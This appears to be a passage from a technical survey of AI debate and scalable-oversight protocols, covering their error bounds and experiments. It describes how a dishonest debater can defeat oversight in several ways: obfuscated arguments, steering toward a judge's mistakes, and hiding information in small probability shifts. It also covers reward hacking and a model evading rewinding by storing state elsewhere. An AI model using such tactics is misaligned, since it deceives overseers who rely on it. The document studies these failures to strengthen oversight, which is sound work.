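Measuring ε over the questions in the claim's own tree makes the rule less severe. Bob then has to replace one answer in nine to defeat the drug report, so Alice can win if ε is below 11%. In the vote over 60 studies with 40 in favour, he has to replace ten, so she can win if ε is below about 17%. But the judges' mistakes must then stay below that share in every tree, including trees where a skilled opponent chose the questions. A low average over many trees doesn't guarantee this, because the mistakes may be concentrated in a few.

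## Debate and flaws that neither side can find

In a debate, a person judges only one leaf of the tree, which the debaters choose. However large the tree is, the judge's error on that leaf is the only human error that can change the result. But the honest debater has to find the flaw in the other side's argument, and a dishonest debater can build arguments whose flaws neither of them can find.

### One path to one leaf

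To debate a decomposition tree, Alice answers the top question, splits it into subquestions and commits to an answer for each. Bob contests one of these answers. Alice then splits that subquestion in the same way, and they continue until they reach a question that a person can judge. Alice wins if the judge agrees with her answer.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 173 primes below 1,024, when there are really 172. She also has to say how many lie in each half of the range. The true counts are 97 and 75, so if hers add up to 173, at least one is wrong, and Bob contests a half whose count is wrong. After ten halvings only one number is left, so the judge does some simple arithmetic and tests one number for primality instead of 1,024.

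The same reasoning works for any tree whose splits are valid, because a wrong answer then always rests on at least one wrong subanswer. If Bob always finds one, a false claim leads to a leaf that Alice has answered wrongly, and she wins only if the judge gets that leaf wrong too. If all of Alice's answers are correct, Bob wins only if the judge is wrong about the leaf he steered to. In both cases

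top error ≤ error on the contested leaf.

The bound no longer includes the factor *q^d*. For a tree of width 3 and depth 10 with AND at every node, the earlier bound was 59 at a leaf error of 0.1%. The new bound is 0.1% if the judge is wrong about 0.1% of contested leaves.

Irving and colleagues also asked which classes of questions debate can settle in principle. They replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If the judge answers alone, it can settle only the questions in the class P. If one debater may show it an answer to check, it can settle those in NP. Each further turn adds another layer to a condition of the form "there is a move such that, for every reply, …". With polynomially many turns, debate can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial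 amount of memory, even if solving them takes exponential time.

This theorem assumes optimal play by debaters with unlimited computing power. A debate about how many primes are below 2²⁰⁰ needs only 200 halvings and one primality test, but an honest Alice has to know the exact counts. The best method that Irving and colleagues cite would take her about 2¹⁰⁰ (10³⁰) steps. They call the result an analogy and don't expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. They also warn that if Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may be able to tell lies he can't refute. Training one model to play both sides avoids that imbalance but doesn't give either side the computing power the theorem assumes.

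### What steering can find

Christiano saw the choice of path as debate's main advantage over amplification. Training may never reach an error deep in an amplification tree. Suppose one of the 59,049 leaves in the example is wrong. Grading 1,000 leaves at random finds it 1.7% of the time, whereas a debater who knows where it is reaches it in ten choices.

Debate can also use shallower trees than amplification. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday, and a person can compare any two destinations. Alice names one and Bob names a better one if it exists, so two statements are enough. An amplification tree that compares 1,024 destinations in pairs needs ten levels. Irving and colleagues add that amplification could gain the same advantage if the model that asks the subquestions were trained to expose errors in the answers.

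A debater can use the same freedom to steer towards the judge's mistakes. Suppose all of Alice's answers are correct and the judge would be wrong about just one leaf in each tree. The judge's average error over all leaves is then 0.0017%. If Bob knows which leaf it is, he contests it every time and always wins, so the judge's error on contested leaves is 100%.

The main difference between debate and a learning reduction is that debaters adapt their choices as they learn more about the judge, while a fixed procedure creates the questions in a learning reduction. An average error rate over a fixed set of questions therefore doesn't describe how well the judge will do in a debate.

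A small experiment by Irving and colleagues shows the effect. Two programs saw a handwritten digit and each claimed a different label, one true and one false. They took turns revealing pixels to a judge, up to six in total. The judge was a neural network trained on randomly chosen pixels. Its errors on random pixels were spread over many pairs of digits, but successful lies were concentrated on 8 and 9. A 5 was easy to pass off as an 8, and a 4 as a 9, probably because the programs could reveal only inked pixels, so the honest one couldn't point to a gap where an 8 would have ink.

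Debate still helped overall. The judge identified 59.4% of digits from random pixels, and the honest player won 88.9% of debates. Part of that gain came from narrowing the judge's choice to two labels. When the liar didn't have to name a label in advance and won if the judge picked any wrong digit, the honest player won 74.4% of debates.

### A flaw that both sides know is there

The bound also assumes that Bob can find a wrong subanswer whenever there is one. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater can often prevent this with an obfuscated argument.

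The simplest example of a flaw that neither side can find uses prime numbers. A very large number *x* is the product of two secret primes. The Miller–Rabin test can quickly show that *x* is composite (not prime) without finding its factors. Nobody knows an efficient way to find the factors, and RSA encryption relies on that. In the version by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Alice claims that *x* is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and *x* into *q* intervals and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob has run the test, so he knows that she is wrong about at least one interval, but he can't tell which. He picks one, she divides it again, and they repeat this until the judge can check whether a single number divides *x*. It almost certainly doesn't, so Alice wins.

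The judge makes no mistake in this debate. The split is valid, the leaf answer is correct, and the two debaters are equally strong. The error comes entirely from Bob's choice of path. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes his position as no better than random guessing. In a tree of width 3 and depth 10 with a single false leaf, his chance of reaching that leaf depends on how often he picks the right branch:

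| Bob picks the false branch at each level | He reaches the false leaf |
|---|---|
| always | 100% |
| 99% of the time | 90% |
| 90% of the time | 35% |
| half the time | 0.1% |
| one time in three (guessing) | 0.0017% |

If Alice's opponent picks a wrong branch with probability at most β at each of the *d* levels, a false claim wins with probability at most *d*β plus the judge's error on false leaves. Debate therefore has two base problems, judging the leaf and locating the false part. Locating the false part may be too hard for any learning algorithm, as in the code-breaking example, and here Alice makes it that hard on purpose.

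The trick also works without factoring. Barnes and Christiano show how to defend any false claim *F* in formal logic. Alice picks a statement *A* that both debaters think is 50% likely to be true, and claims both *A* and "*A* implies *F*". Together these prove *F*. Because *F* is false, exactly one of them is false: the implication if *A* is true, and *A* otherwise. She can defend each part in a similar way with a new uncertain statement. Every split is valid, and ten rounds produce 1,024 leaves, exactly one of which is false. If the debaters know nothing more about the statements she picked, each leaf is equally likely to be the false one.

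Changing who wins when nobody finds a flaw doesn't solve the problem. Suppose Bob wins whenever he says that the argument must contain a mistake somewhere. A dishonest Bob can then win against a long, correct argument by saying the same thing. The judge can tell a correct argument from a flawed one only by checking a large share of the steps, because almost every step in the flawed argument is also right.

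For prime numbers, an honest debater might explain that proofs about primality tests are much easier to check than claims about factors, so Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate. They worry about cases where the expert distrusts an argument because of a feeling built up over many similar problems that is hard to justify to a judge step by step.

### Debates about physics

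Barnes and Christiano ran into the problem while testing debate with people. The debaters argued about physics questions, such as one about a ball on a string, before judges who knew less physics. Early judges were often inattentive, so the researchers screened for people who answered all five reasoning questions correctly but missed at least one easy physics question.

They then changed the rules to close loopholes. Dishonest debaters avoided precise answers, so the new rules required explicit claims and objections. Some debaters made ambiguous statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them, so the researchers introduced cross-examination, in which an opponent can question a copy of the debater from the moment of the statement. The copy doesn't know where the debate went next, so it can't adjust its answer. With human debaters, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the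 debate played the copy.

These fixes did not stop obfuscated arguments. To build one, a debater picks a relevant subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely if it is wrong, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats. Eventually the debater is either defending something true or has accumulated enough false assumptions to support almost anything. Barnes and Christiano could do this for all the physics questions they were studying.

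Honest arguments could look much the same. One had about 30 nodes with less than half of the tree expanded, and the largest disagreement at a leaf was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

This is good evidence that the problem arises in ordinary language, even without cryptography, but it doesn't show how often. The report gives no win rates, and the researchers hadn't systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws.

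They concluded that one can trust an argument only if a random search would find a flaw whenever the conclusion is false. The argument has to be either small or so robust that its conclusion can be false only if many steps are. For example, if a false conclusion requires at least a tenth of the leaves to be false, checking 44 random leaves finds a false one 99% of the time. This restriction reduces the problems that debate between polynomial-time players can decide from PSPACE to MA, the class of problems whose solutions a fast randomised algorithm can check. Amplification has a similar problem when its tree contains questions the model can't answer. It may be impossible to tell such a tree from a good one without unpacking all of it.

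Newer experiments mostly test other parts of debate. In the reading experiments in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a judge who hasn't read a story decides between debaters who can show certified quotes from it. This is a reasonable test of whether debate brings out relevant evidence, but the judge can check a quote immediately, so there is little opportunity to hide a flaw in a long argument.

Two other projects tested debate with AI judges. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used tasks in code, logic and mathematics. Debate did better than consultancy, in which a single model advises the judge, but only when the judge was above a certain ability level. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a model trained directly on an AI judge's scores kept getting higher scores on mathematics problems while its true accuracy peaked early and then fell.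 Training with debate reduced this problem. Both results are encouraging, but neither shows whether an honest debater can find a flaw that its opponent has spread over a large tree.

The closest test is *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026), which trained models on prover-estimator debate, a protocol designed to prevent obfuscation, using questions about long passages. The models settled into uninformative play or exploited weaknesses in the player that estimates probabilities. This is a reason to worry about training, but it is weak evidence about obfuscated arguments, because the models had only a billion parameters and sometimes failed to produce a valid probability.

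### Writing out every step

Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by requiring Alice to show her whole argument. In the basic protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, she writes it out as *T* steps, each simple enough for a person to judge. Bob names one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads that step and whatever it directly depends on, and makes at most one human judgment. Alice wins if the step is correct.

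An honest Bob can always win against a false argument, because he can go through all *T* steps and predict what a person would say about each. If Alice is honest, her argument has no wrong step for Bob to name. Under the theorem, the honest side needs only about *T* log *T* steps of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgments stays constant as *T* grows. "Doubly-efficient" means that the work is feasible for both the honest debater and the judge, whereas the PSPACE theorem limits only the judge's work.

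The proof assumes that the debaters can predict human judgments very accurately, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues say may overestimate AI systems. The guarantee also fails if real judges are wrong about even one of the *T* steps, because a dishonest Bob who knows this can name that step and defeat a sound argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to judges who are wrong on some questions.

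### When people disagree

People often give different answers to the same question, so the full protocol treats each judgment as a random draw from a population, a case Irving and colleagues left open in 2018. If every step of an argument involves chance, a dishonest Alice can choose a convenient outcome each time. No single outcome looks suspicious, but the final result may be extremely unlikely.

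To prevent this, Alice has to state the probability of a yes at each step, and the two debaters then draw the outcome together. Each supplies a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and keep only the fractional part. The result is uniformly random if either debater is honest, and Alice records a yes if it is no larger than her stated probability. Bob can stop the debate at any step and object to the probability.

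In the paper's example, Alice is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and has to exclude studies with clear methodological flaws. She says there is a 75% chance that a person would find such a flaw in a particular study. If Bob objects, the judge asks many people about that study. Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%.

Small errors in these probabilities could still add up over a long argument, so the theorem requires a Lipschitz condition. A procedure is *K*-Lipschitz if changing the probability of a yes by at most δ on every question changes the probability of the final yes by less than *K*δ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast averaging many yes-or-no answers, which is robust, with checking whether the number of yes answers is odd or even, which is fragile. Changing every probability by 0.1 percentage points moves the average by at most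 0.1 points. But if 1,000 answers should all be yes and each has an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, the odd-or-even check gives the wrong result 43% of the time.

*K* resembles the stability constant ρ, but it applies to answers drawn independently, while ρ also covers mistakes that coincide. For AND over three answers that should all be yes, both constants are 3. For a majority vote over three answers that should all be the same, ρ is 1.5 but *K* only has to exceed 1.125. The Lipschitz condition is therefore easier to meet, but it gives less protection against mistakes that people share.

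The number of human judgments grows as *K*², so the protocol saves human effort only if *K* is well below √*T*. Even a constant number of judgments can be far too many. In the published protocol, the judge draws 192*d*² log 100 samples, where *d* is 150*K* rounded up. For *K* = 1, that is about 20 million human answers about one contested step. The proof isn't optimized to reduce this number, but the judge has to detect an error of 1/600 in Alice's probability, and estimating a probability that precisely takes about 350,000 answers even by ordinary statistical standards.

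Since the judge accepts small errors, Alice can also shift her probabilities slightly and still win. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show that she can do this to convey information unrelated to the question. She can convey only a tiny amount in each round, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose a check for small biases that persist over many rounds, which limits this strategy but doesn't rule out others. So even when the verdict is correct, the debate may have affected the judge in other ways.

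### The price of a complete argument

The larger drawback is that Alice has to write out everything. In their 2026 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a model that submits a large change to a computer program. The model would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer every plausible criticism in advance.

For some questions this may be impossible. A model may have learned a shortcut from its training data that answers a question in a few steps, while an argument that people can follow would have to go through much of that data. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about this research, considers writing out the short version and expanding only the step that Bob contests. If the short version has 10,000 steps and each expands into 10,000 steps that people can follow, the complete argument has 100 million steps, but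 this debate needs only 20,000.

However, the compromise brings back the problem of obfuscated arguments. Some steps in the short version may be claims, such as whether an interval contains a factor, that neither debater can check without expanding them. Alice can get one of these wrong without either side knowing which, and Bob may again have to expand them all to find the error.

The post suggests letting Bob test whether Alice can answer the kind of question she relies on. If the questions are about factoring, he can multiply two primes and ask a fresh copy of Alice whether some interval contains a factor of the product. He knows the answer, so he can catch her if she only pretends to know it. This works only if she can't tell his planted questions from real ones, and for some problems Bob can't create planted questions at all. One example is a proof-of-work puzzle, where finding a solution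 requires a huge search and there is no known way to create a puzzle together with its solution.

A commenter objected that Alice could answer "I don't know" to the planted questions. That would count against her only if the planted questions were about as hard as the ones in her argument, and the researchers replied that they didn't know how to usefully define such a similarity. Some of them later developed prover-estimator debate, in which Bob estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true and no longer has to find the flaw.

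## Debate protocols with proved error bounds

In two newer protocols, Bob doesn't have to search for a hidden flaw. In prover-estimator debate, he only estimates probabilities. In sensitivity-based debate, he works out how strongly the conclusion depends on each subclaim and picks one at random. The proofs for both hold however well Alice hides a flaw, but both protocols require her arguments to be stable.

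### Prover-estimator debate

Alice, the prover, defends a claim, and Bob, the estimator, states probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues fix a stability limit ρ in advance. In the July 2026 version, a debate over a tree of width *q* and depth *d* goes as follows:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. The protocol draws a yes or a no with that probability and pays Alice 1/ρ^(*d*+1) if it matches her answer.
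2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into *q* subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. The protocol draws one combination and applies the aggregator, which returns 1 for yes and 0 for no.
4. If Alice said "too low", she earns the result minus Bob's earlier probability. If she said "too high", she earns the reverse. "About right" earns nothing.
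5. Alice picks a subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for it. At a leaf, a human answer replaces the drawn result.

The payments in step 4 have a weight of 1/ρ^*d* at the first split, and the weight grows by a factor of ρ per level until it reaches 1 at the leaf. Bob loses whatever Alice earns. After the opening prize, she profits only if she knows which way his estimates are wrong.

For example, suppose Alice's obfuscated argument that *x* is prime splits the possible factors up to the square root of *x* into three intervals. One interval contains a factor, but neither side can tell which. Bob gives her claim a probability of 0 and says that exactly one interval contains a factor, each equally likely to be the one. Every combination the protocol draws then has one false subclaim, so AND returns no, which agrees with Bob's probability of 0.

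Alice now has to pick an interval, and Bob's probability of "no factor" for it is 2/3. If she says this is too low and the judge checks the interval, she gains 1/3 two times in three and loses 2/3 one time in three. On average she gains nothing, and Bob never had to find the factor.

The example also shows why Bob gives probabilities for combinations. If he treated the intervals as independent, all three would be free of factors about 30% of the time (8/27). That would contradict the probability of 0 he gave the whole claim, and Alice could profit by saying "too low".

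### What an honest prover earns

Suppose Alice's answer is correct, she can answer every subclaim in her tree, and every split is ρ-stable. Then, by the completeness theorem, she can earn at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on average, whatever Bob does. She does this by truthfully reporting the direction of his errors and always picking the subclaim where he is furthest off.

Let *e*₀ be the error in Bob's probability for the main claim, and *e*ⱼ his error on the subclaim that Alice picks at the *j*-th split. Alice earns (1 − *e*₀)/ρ^(*d*+1) on average from the opening prize. At the *j*-th split, each of Bob's subclaim probabilities is off by at most *e*ⱼ, so by stability the combined result is wrong with probability at most ρ*e*ⱼ. Alice therefore earns at least (*e*ⱼ₋₁ − ρ*e*ⱼ) times the weight for that level. At the leaf she earns *e*_*d*.

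Because the weights grow by exactly ρ per level, whatever Bob saves at one split by misjudging the subclaims, he pays back at the next. The middle terms cancel, which leaves

Alice's payoff ≥ 1/ρ^(*d*+1) + *e*₀ × (1/ρ^*d* − 1/ρ^(*d*+1)).

The last term is never negative, so Bob can't gain by lying. With ρ = 1.5 and *d* = 2, for example, Alice receives 0.296 if Bob is honest. If he gives her true claim only 40%, the opening prize falls to 0.119. But to stay consistent with the 40%, he then needs an error of at least 0.4 on some subclaim and at least 0.267 at a leaf. Alice collects the leaf error, which brings her total to at least 0.385.

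### An estimator built by online learning

The soundness theorem limits what Alice can earn by giving wrong answers. For every strategy she might use, there is a Bob who holds her average payoff to at most

(probability that her answer is correct)/ρ^(*d*+1) + η,

where the average is over a fixed distribution of questions, and η can be as small as one likes if Bob can do enough computation. No stability is needed here. Alice may split a claim in any way she likes, into subclaims that nobody can answer.

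Bob doesn't have to know the truth, as long as his probabilities are good enough that Alice can't tell his subanswers from correct ones. The proof makes this precise using tests, which are small computations that may consult Alice's strategy. Each test takes a question, a set of subanswers and Bob's probabilities, and returns a score between −1 and 1. Bob succeeds if, for every test, the average score on correct subanswers and the average score on subanswers drawn from his distribution differ by less than δ.

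Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct such a Bob by online gradient descent, a standard no-regret algorithm:

1. Start with equal probabilities for all 2^*q* combinations of subanswers.
2. Look for a test that tells Bob's subanswers from the correct ones by at least δ.
3. If there is one, shift his probabilities in the direction the test indicates, and adjust them so that they are valid probabilities again.
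4. Repeat until no test succeeds.

The regret bound shows that this stops. Each round's loss is the gap that the current test found, so it is at least δ. The comparison strategy is the truth itself, whose loss is always zero. After *T* rounds, Bob's average loss can exceed that of the truth by at most 3√(2^*q*/*T*). Hence δ ≤ 3√(2^*q*/*T*), or

*T* ≤ 9 × 2^*q*/δ².

For three subclaims and δ = 1%, that is at most 720,000 corrections. Halving δ raises the limit to 2.88 million.

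DAgger's proof uses a regret bound to show that at least one of the learned policies is good. Here the bound limits how many corrections Bob can need, and therefore how large he has to be. The finished Bob applies all the corrections in order, and for each one he consults Alice's strategy on every combination of subanswers. Alice can earn at most 2δ per level from such a Bob, so δ has to be about η/(2*d*). His total computation is of order *q* × 2^(3*q*) × *n* × *d*²/η² for questions of length *n*, so halving η quadruples it.

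Nobody can run this construction, because step 2 compares Bob's subanswers with the correct ones. It proves only that a suitable Bob of limited size exists, and ordinary training would still have to produce one. Guan and Hou trained small models on this protocol, but the training did not produce a suitable Bob.

### From payoffs to correct answers

Suppose stability fails on at most a fraction ε of questions, and Alice is unable to answer her own subclaims on at most another fraction ε. Honesty then earns her at least (1 − 2ε)/ρ^(*d*+1) on average. A strategy that is wrong on a fraction γ of questions earns at most (1 − γ)/ρ^(*d*+1) + η against a good Bob. Suppose also that training gets both players close enough to their best strategies and that η is at most ε/ρ^(*d*+1). Then if γ is 5ε or more, Alice would do better by being honest. At equilibrium she therefore answers correctly with probability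 above 1 − 5ε, which is 95% for ε = 1%.

This result depends on small payoffs. In the tree of width 3 and depth 10 with unanimous majority votes, where ρ = 1.5, an Alice who is always right is guaranteed a payoff of only 0.0116 per debate. Reaching 95% accuracy requires an η of about 0.0001. The tree has only 59,049 leaves, but the bound on Bob's size is then about 10¹³ times the length of the question, ignoring constants.

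That figure is a proved upper bound, and a trained estimator may need far less. Since η has to shrink along with 1/ρ^(*d*+1), Bob's work grows roughly as ρ^(2*d*), while the tree grows as *q*^*d*. So the theorem guarantees Bob less work than checking the whole tree only if the tree is deep and ρ is below √*q*.

The number of debates needed is more encouraging. If Bob picks subclaims at random in ordinary recursive debate, he needs about *q*^*d* training debates to catch a single hidden flaw. Prover-estimator debate needs on the order of ρ^*d*. In this tree, that is 58 debates instead of 59,049.

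The error in the 2025 theorem came from measuring Bob's mistakes by conditional probabilities, the chance of each subanswer given the ones already drawn. Suppose three votes should all be yes, but 10% of the time Bob says all three are no. His overall probability for each vote is off by only 10 percentage points, but once the first vote is no, his conditional probability for the second is off by 100 points. The old condition covered only distributions whose conditional errors were all small, so it gave no guarantee when Bob's mistakes coincide.

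The 2025 theorem also assumed ρ = 1/2, so that errors would halve at each step up the tree. The corrected definition rules this out.

### Drawing a subclaim by its weight

Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol in October 2026. Alice again splits the claim, but she also commits to a yes or no for every subclaim, and these answers must together produce her answer to the claim. Bob then solves the dual program for the aggregator at her answers. If the result is above the limit ρ, her argument is too sensitive and she loses at once. Otherwise he draws one subclaim, with probability proportional to its dual weight, and the debate continues there. At a leaf, Alice wins if the human judge agrees with her.

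Weights computed from Alice's claimed answers are enough to catch her. Suppose her answer to the current claim is wrong. Some of her subanswers must then be wrong too, because correct ones would have given the correct result. Reversing exactly the wrong ones gives the correct subanswers and so changes the combined result. The wrong subanswers therefore form a sensitive block at the answers she claimed, and their weights add up to at least 1. All the weights together add up to at most ρ, so Bob draws a wrong subanswer with probability at least 1/ρ. The same reasoning applies at the next level, and after *d* levels

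P(Alice loses) ≥ 1/ρ^*d*.

Bob never needs to know which subanswers are wrong, so it doesn't help Alice to make them hard to check.

Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 studies support a treatment, and says that 66 of them do. A majority needs 50, so if her claim is false, at least 17 of the 66 don't support the treatment. The dual program gives 66/17, or about 3.9, which is within a limit of ρ = 4. Bob picks one of the 66 at random. If the claim is false, he has at least a 17/66 chance, or about 26%, of picking a study that doesn't support the treatment.

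If each study's verdict depends on 99 subclaims, and each of those on 99 more, the tree has 970,299 leaves. One run of the protocol catches a false claim with probability at least 1/4³ = 1/64. The chance of catching it is at least 99% after 293 runs, each of which takes one human judgment.

All this assumes the judge is always right about a leaf. If judges err on 0.1% of the leaves that come up, an honest Alice loses at least one of the 293 runs about 25% of the time. An overseer could instead measure how often she loses, since a false claim should fail in at least 1 run in 64, but this works only if judges err on clearly fewer than 1 leaf in 64. So ρ^*d* times the leaf error must still be well below 1, as in the error reduction for a whole tree.

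The protocol helps with choosing which leaves to measure. Bob's task is mechanical, so a program could do it, and then no opponent would steer the debate towards leaves that the judges get wrong. Alice still has some influence over which leaves the debate reaches, because she writes the subclaims and her answers determine the weights.

### Why a better protocol would need a new assumption

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if human judgment is a black box. They assume that Bob is honest and works with the judge as a single checker that can see the whole tree. Even then, if the sensitivity at every node is at least ρ, the checker needs about ρ^*d* queries to human judgment to tell a true claim from a false one.

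The proof uses the adversary's side of the linear program, which gives a probability distribution over sensitive sets of leaves. Any given leaf belongs to the drawn set with probability at most 1/ρ^*d*. A checker that queries *m* leaves therefore queries one in the drawn set with probability at most *m*/ρ^*d*, so the same bound holds for at least one fixed set. Reversing the human answers on that set would change the correct answer at the top, but the checker would usually receive the same answers to its queries. For ρ = 4 and three levels, being right 99% of the time takes at least 63 queries, and the protocol's 293 is within a factor of five of that.

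These queries include Bob's predictions of what people would say, so the bound covers more than human time. In doubly-efficient debate, Bob goes through every leaf and the judge looks at only one.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits of the question and the debate a judge has to read when the debaters have unlimited computing power. As in doubly-efficient debate, Alice writes out every step of the computation and Bob points to a wrong one. The judge reads the step's location, its result and its two inputs. For a computation with *s* steps, the judge reads at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits, or 23 bits for a million steps.

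In general, the judge needs a number of bits proportional to log *n* for any question of length *n* that debate can settle efficiently. Brown-Cohen and colleagues put this at around 20 bits for a million-bit input, regardless of how hard the problem is. That figure is somewhat low, because their formula gives up to 43 bits for a computation with *n*² steps. Most of these bits only specify where the judge should look. The larger limitation is that Bob has to find the wrong step, and an obfuscated argument prevents this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the logarithmic figure still holds when debaters have limited computing power.

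Li and colleagues see two possible ways past their lower bound. Bob might exploit his ability to solve the same problems as Alice, or a protocol might assume something about the structure of human judgment. Complexity theorists get much stronger proof systems by using the code of the computation they check, but no such code is available for human judgment.

### What the two guarantees promise

| | Prover-estimator debate | Sensitivity-based debate |
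|---|---|---|
| Bob's task | Give probabilities for all combinations of subanswers | Solve a linear program and draw a subclaim |
| Choice of the next subclaim | Alice's | Random, by weight |
| Result for false claims | Lower payoff on average over many questions | Each one loses with probability at least 1/ρ^*d* |
| Equilibrium | Stackelberg, with Alice leading | Dominant strategies |

In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player (the leader) commits to a strategy and the other plays the best reply to it. Prover-estimator debate needs this order because the construction of Bob uses Alice's strategy, so hers must be fixed first. A Bob who does well against the current Alice may fail against the Alice that further training produces. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always learns from debates against a near-best reply.

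A dominant strategy is one that does best whatever the other player does. In the newer protocol, Bob follows the same instructions against every Alice, and an honest Alice with a stable argument beats every Bob. Li and colleagues expect training towards such strategies to be much more stable. The protocol also works better when a claim is split into many subclaims. For 99 subclaims, the factor 2^(3*q*) in the older protocol's complexity is about 10⁸⁹. The dual program can also have exponentially many constraints, but for a majority vote the solution is a simple formula.

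The difference between average and worst case matters most when some questions are more important than others. If Alice is right on 95% of questions in prover-estimator debate, the other 5% could include every question about one important subject, and the theorem would still hold. The sensitivity-based guarantee applies to each question separately, but it helps in practice only if the protocol is run often enough on that question, since a single run in the example may catch a false claim only 1 time in 64.

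### True claims that both protocols reject

Neither protocol reliably accepts a true claim if every argument for it is unstable. Consider a correct proof with 100 steps, checked at a single level with a limit of ρ = 4. In prover-estimator debate, Bob can give the claim a probability of 0 and say that exactly one step is wrong, with a 1% chance for each. His estimates are consistent, and Alice, who knows that every step is right, can earn only 0.01 by contesting one. A stable argument would have earned her at least 1/16, or about 0.06. The protocol can't distinguish this case from one in which the argument has a single hidden flaw and Bob's reply is right.

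This makes the protocol less useful but not less safe, since the bound on false claims doesn't depend on stability. But it means that even when both debaters know the correct answer, training may not reward Alice for giving it. In sensitivity-based debate, the overseer can accept more arguments by raising the limit, at the cost of more human judgments. For the three-level tree with 99 subclaims per split, the trade-off is:

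| Limit on ρ | Studies out of 99 that must support the claim | Judgments for a 99% chance of catching a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98 | 35 |
| 4 | 66 | 293 |
| 10 | 55 | 4,603 |
| 50 | 50 | about 576,000 |

The limit can also reward exaggeration. Suppose 60 of the 99 studies really support the treatment, so the claim is true. Under a limit of 4, an honest Alice loses at once because 60/11 is about 5.5, which exceeds the limit. If she says that 66 support it, she passes the check but must defend six false subclaims. Over 293 runs, Bob catches her with probability at least 81%, but she would certainly have lost by being honest. Honesty is the dominant strategy only where a stable argument exists.

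Small unstable arguments are still practical to check, because the work required depends on the product of the sensitivities along a path. The nine checks in the drug report have ρ = 3 at each of two levels, so a single run catches a false report with probability at least 1/9. Long chains of informal reasoning in which every step has to be right take much more work, since a proof checker can't handle them.

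### Proofs without a second debater

Debate generally assumes that one of the two models argues for the truth. Chen and colleagues object that this requires the models to have equal abilities and the right incentives, which may not be realistic. They ask what an overseer can verify using a single untrusted model.

*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that this is impossible in general. Its oracle is a black box that returns a random but fixed answer to each question. For any *t*, there are *t*-step computations consulting the oracle that no verifier can check with a number of queries that grows more slowly than *t*. Questioning the prover over many rounds doesn't help, nor does assuming that a cheating prover has limited computing power.

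The obstacle is again a result that depends on every answer. If a model reports whether the number of yes answers to 10,000 questions is odd or even, a verifier who checks 100 of the answers will miss a single false answer 99% of the time. In debate, an honest opponent who knows the answers can point the verifier to the false one.

The single-prover protocols avoid the impossibility result by accepting only robust computations, whose output stays the same even if up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. The model supplies a full list of claimed oracle answers and proves by standard methods that they lead to the claimed output. If that output is wrong, more than a fraction ε of the answers must be wrong, so the verifier can detect the error by checking a random sample. For ε = 5%, checking 90 answers finds a wrong one with 99% probability, however large the computation is.

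The hard part is stopping the model from changing its answers once it learns which ones the verifier will check. In one of Chen and colleagues' protocols, the model commits to its answers with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that makes later changes detectable. This keeps the verifier's work small but assumes that a cheating model can't break the cryptography. Another protocol works even against a model with unlimited computing power, but the verifier's running time grows with the size of the computation. Chen and colleagues also show that a single query is enough if the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, a simple kind of formula, but there is little reason to think that human judgment has that form.

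*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) relies on the overseer controlling the machine the model runs on. After the model has worked out its answers, the verifier saves the model's state, asks for one item, restores the saved state and asks for the next. The model's reply to one request therefore can't depend on the others. This needs no cryptography, takes a number of oracle queries proportional to 1/ε, and keeps an honest model's work roughly proportional to the size of the computation. The guarantee fails if the model can store information anywhere the verifier doesn't restore, which would be a serious risk for an agent with access to files or the internet.

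An experiment tested the protocol on handwritten digits, with a neural network as the judge. Each computation showed the network many random sets of six pixels from one image and took a majority vote on whether the image was a given digit. The largest computation used 67 million judgments. The verifier needed only about 76 judgments, had a less than one in a trillion chance of accepting a wrong result, and took an eighth as long as direct evaluation. The model that produced the proof took about 60 times as long as direct evaluation.

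The experiment shows that the method runs at scale, but the task was very favourable. The sampling calculation shows that 76 checks give that level of certainty only if about 30% of the judgments have to be wrong before the result changes. If 1% wrong judgments were enough to change the result, the verifier would need about 2,800 checks.

Single-prover proofs also need the whole computation laid out in advance, and the model has to produce every answer in it. In sensitivity-based debate, Alice builds the tree as she goes and expands only the path that Bob draws. She can therefore defend a conclusion whose full argument would be too long to write, if she can answer the subclaims that come up.

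## From a low average error to reliable use

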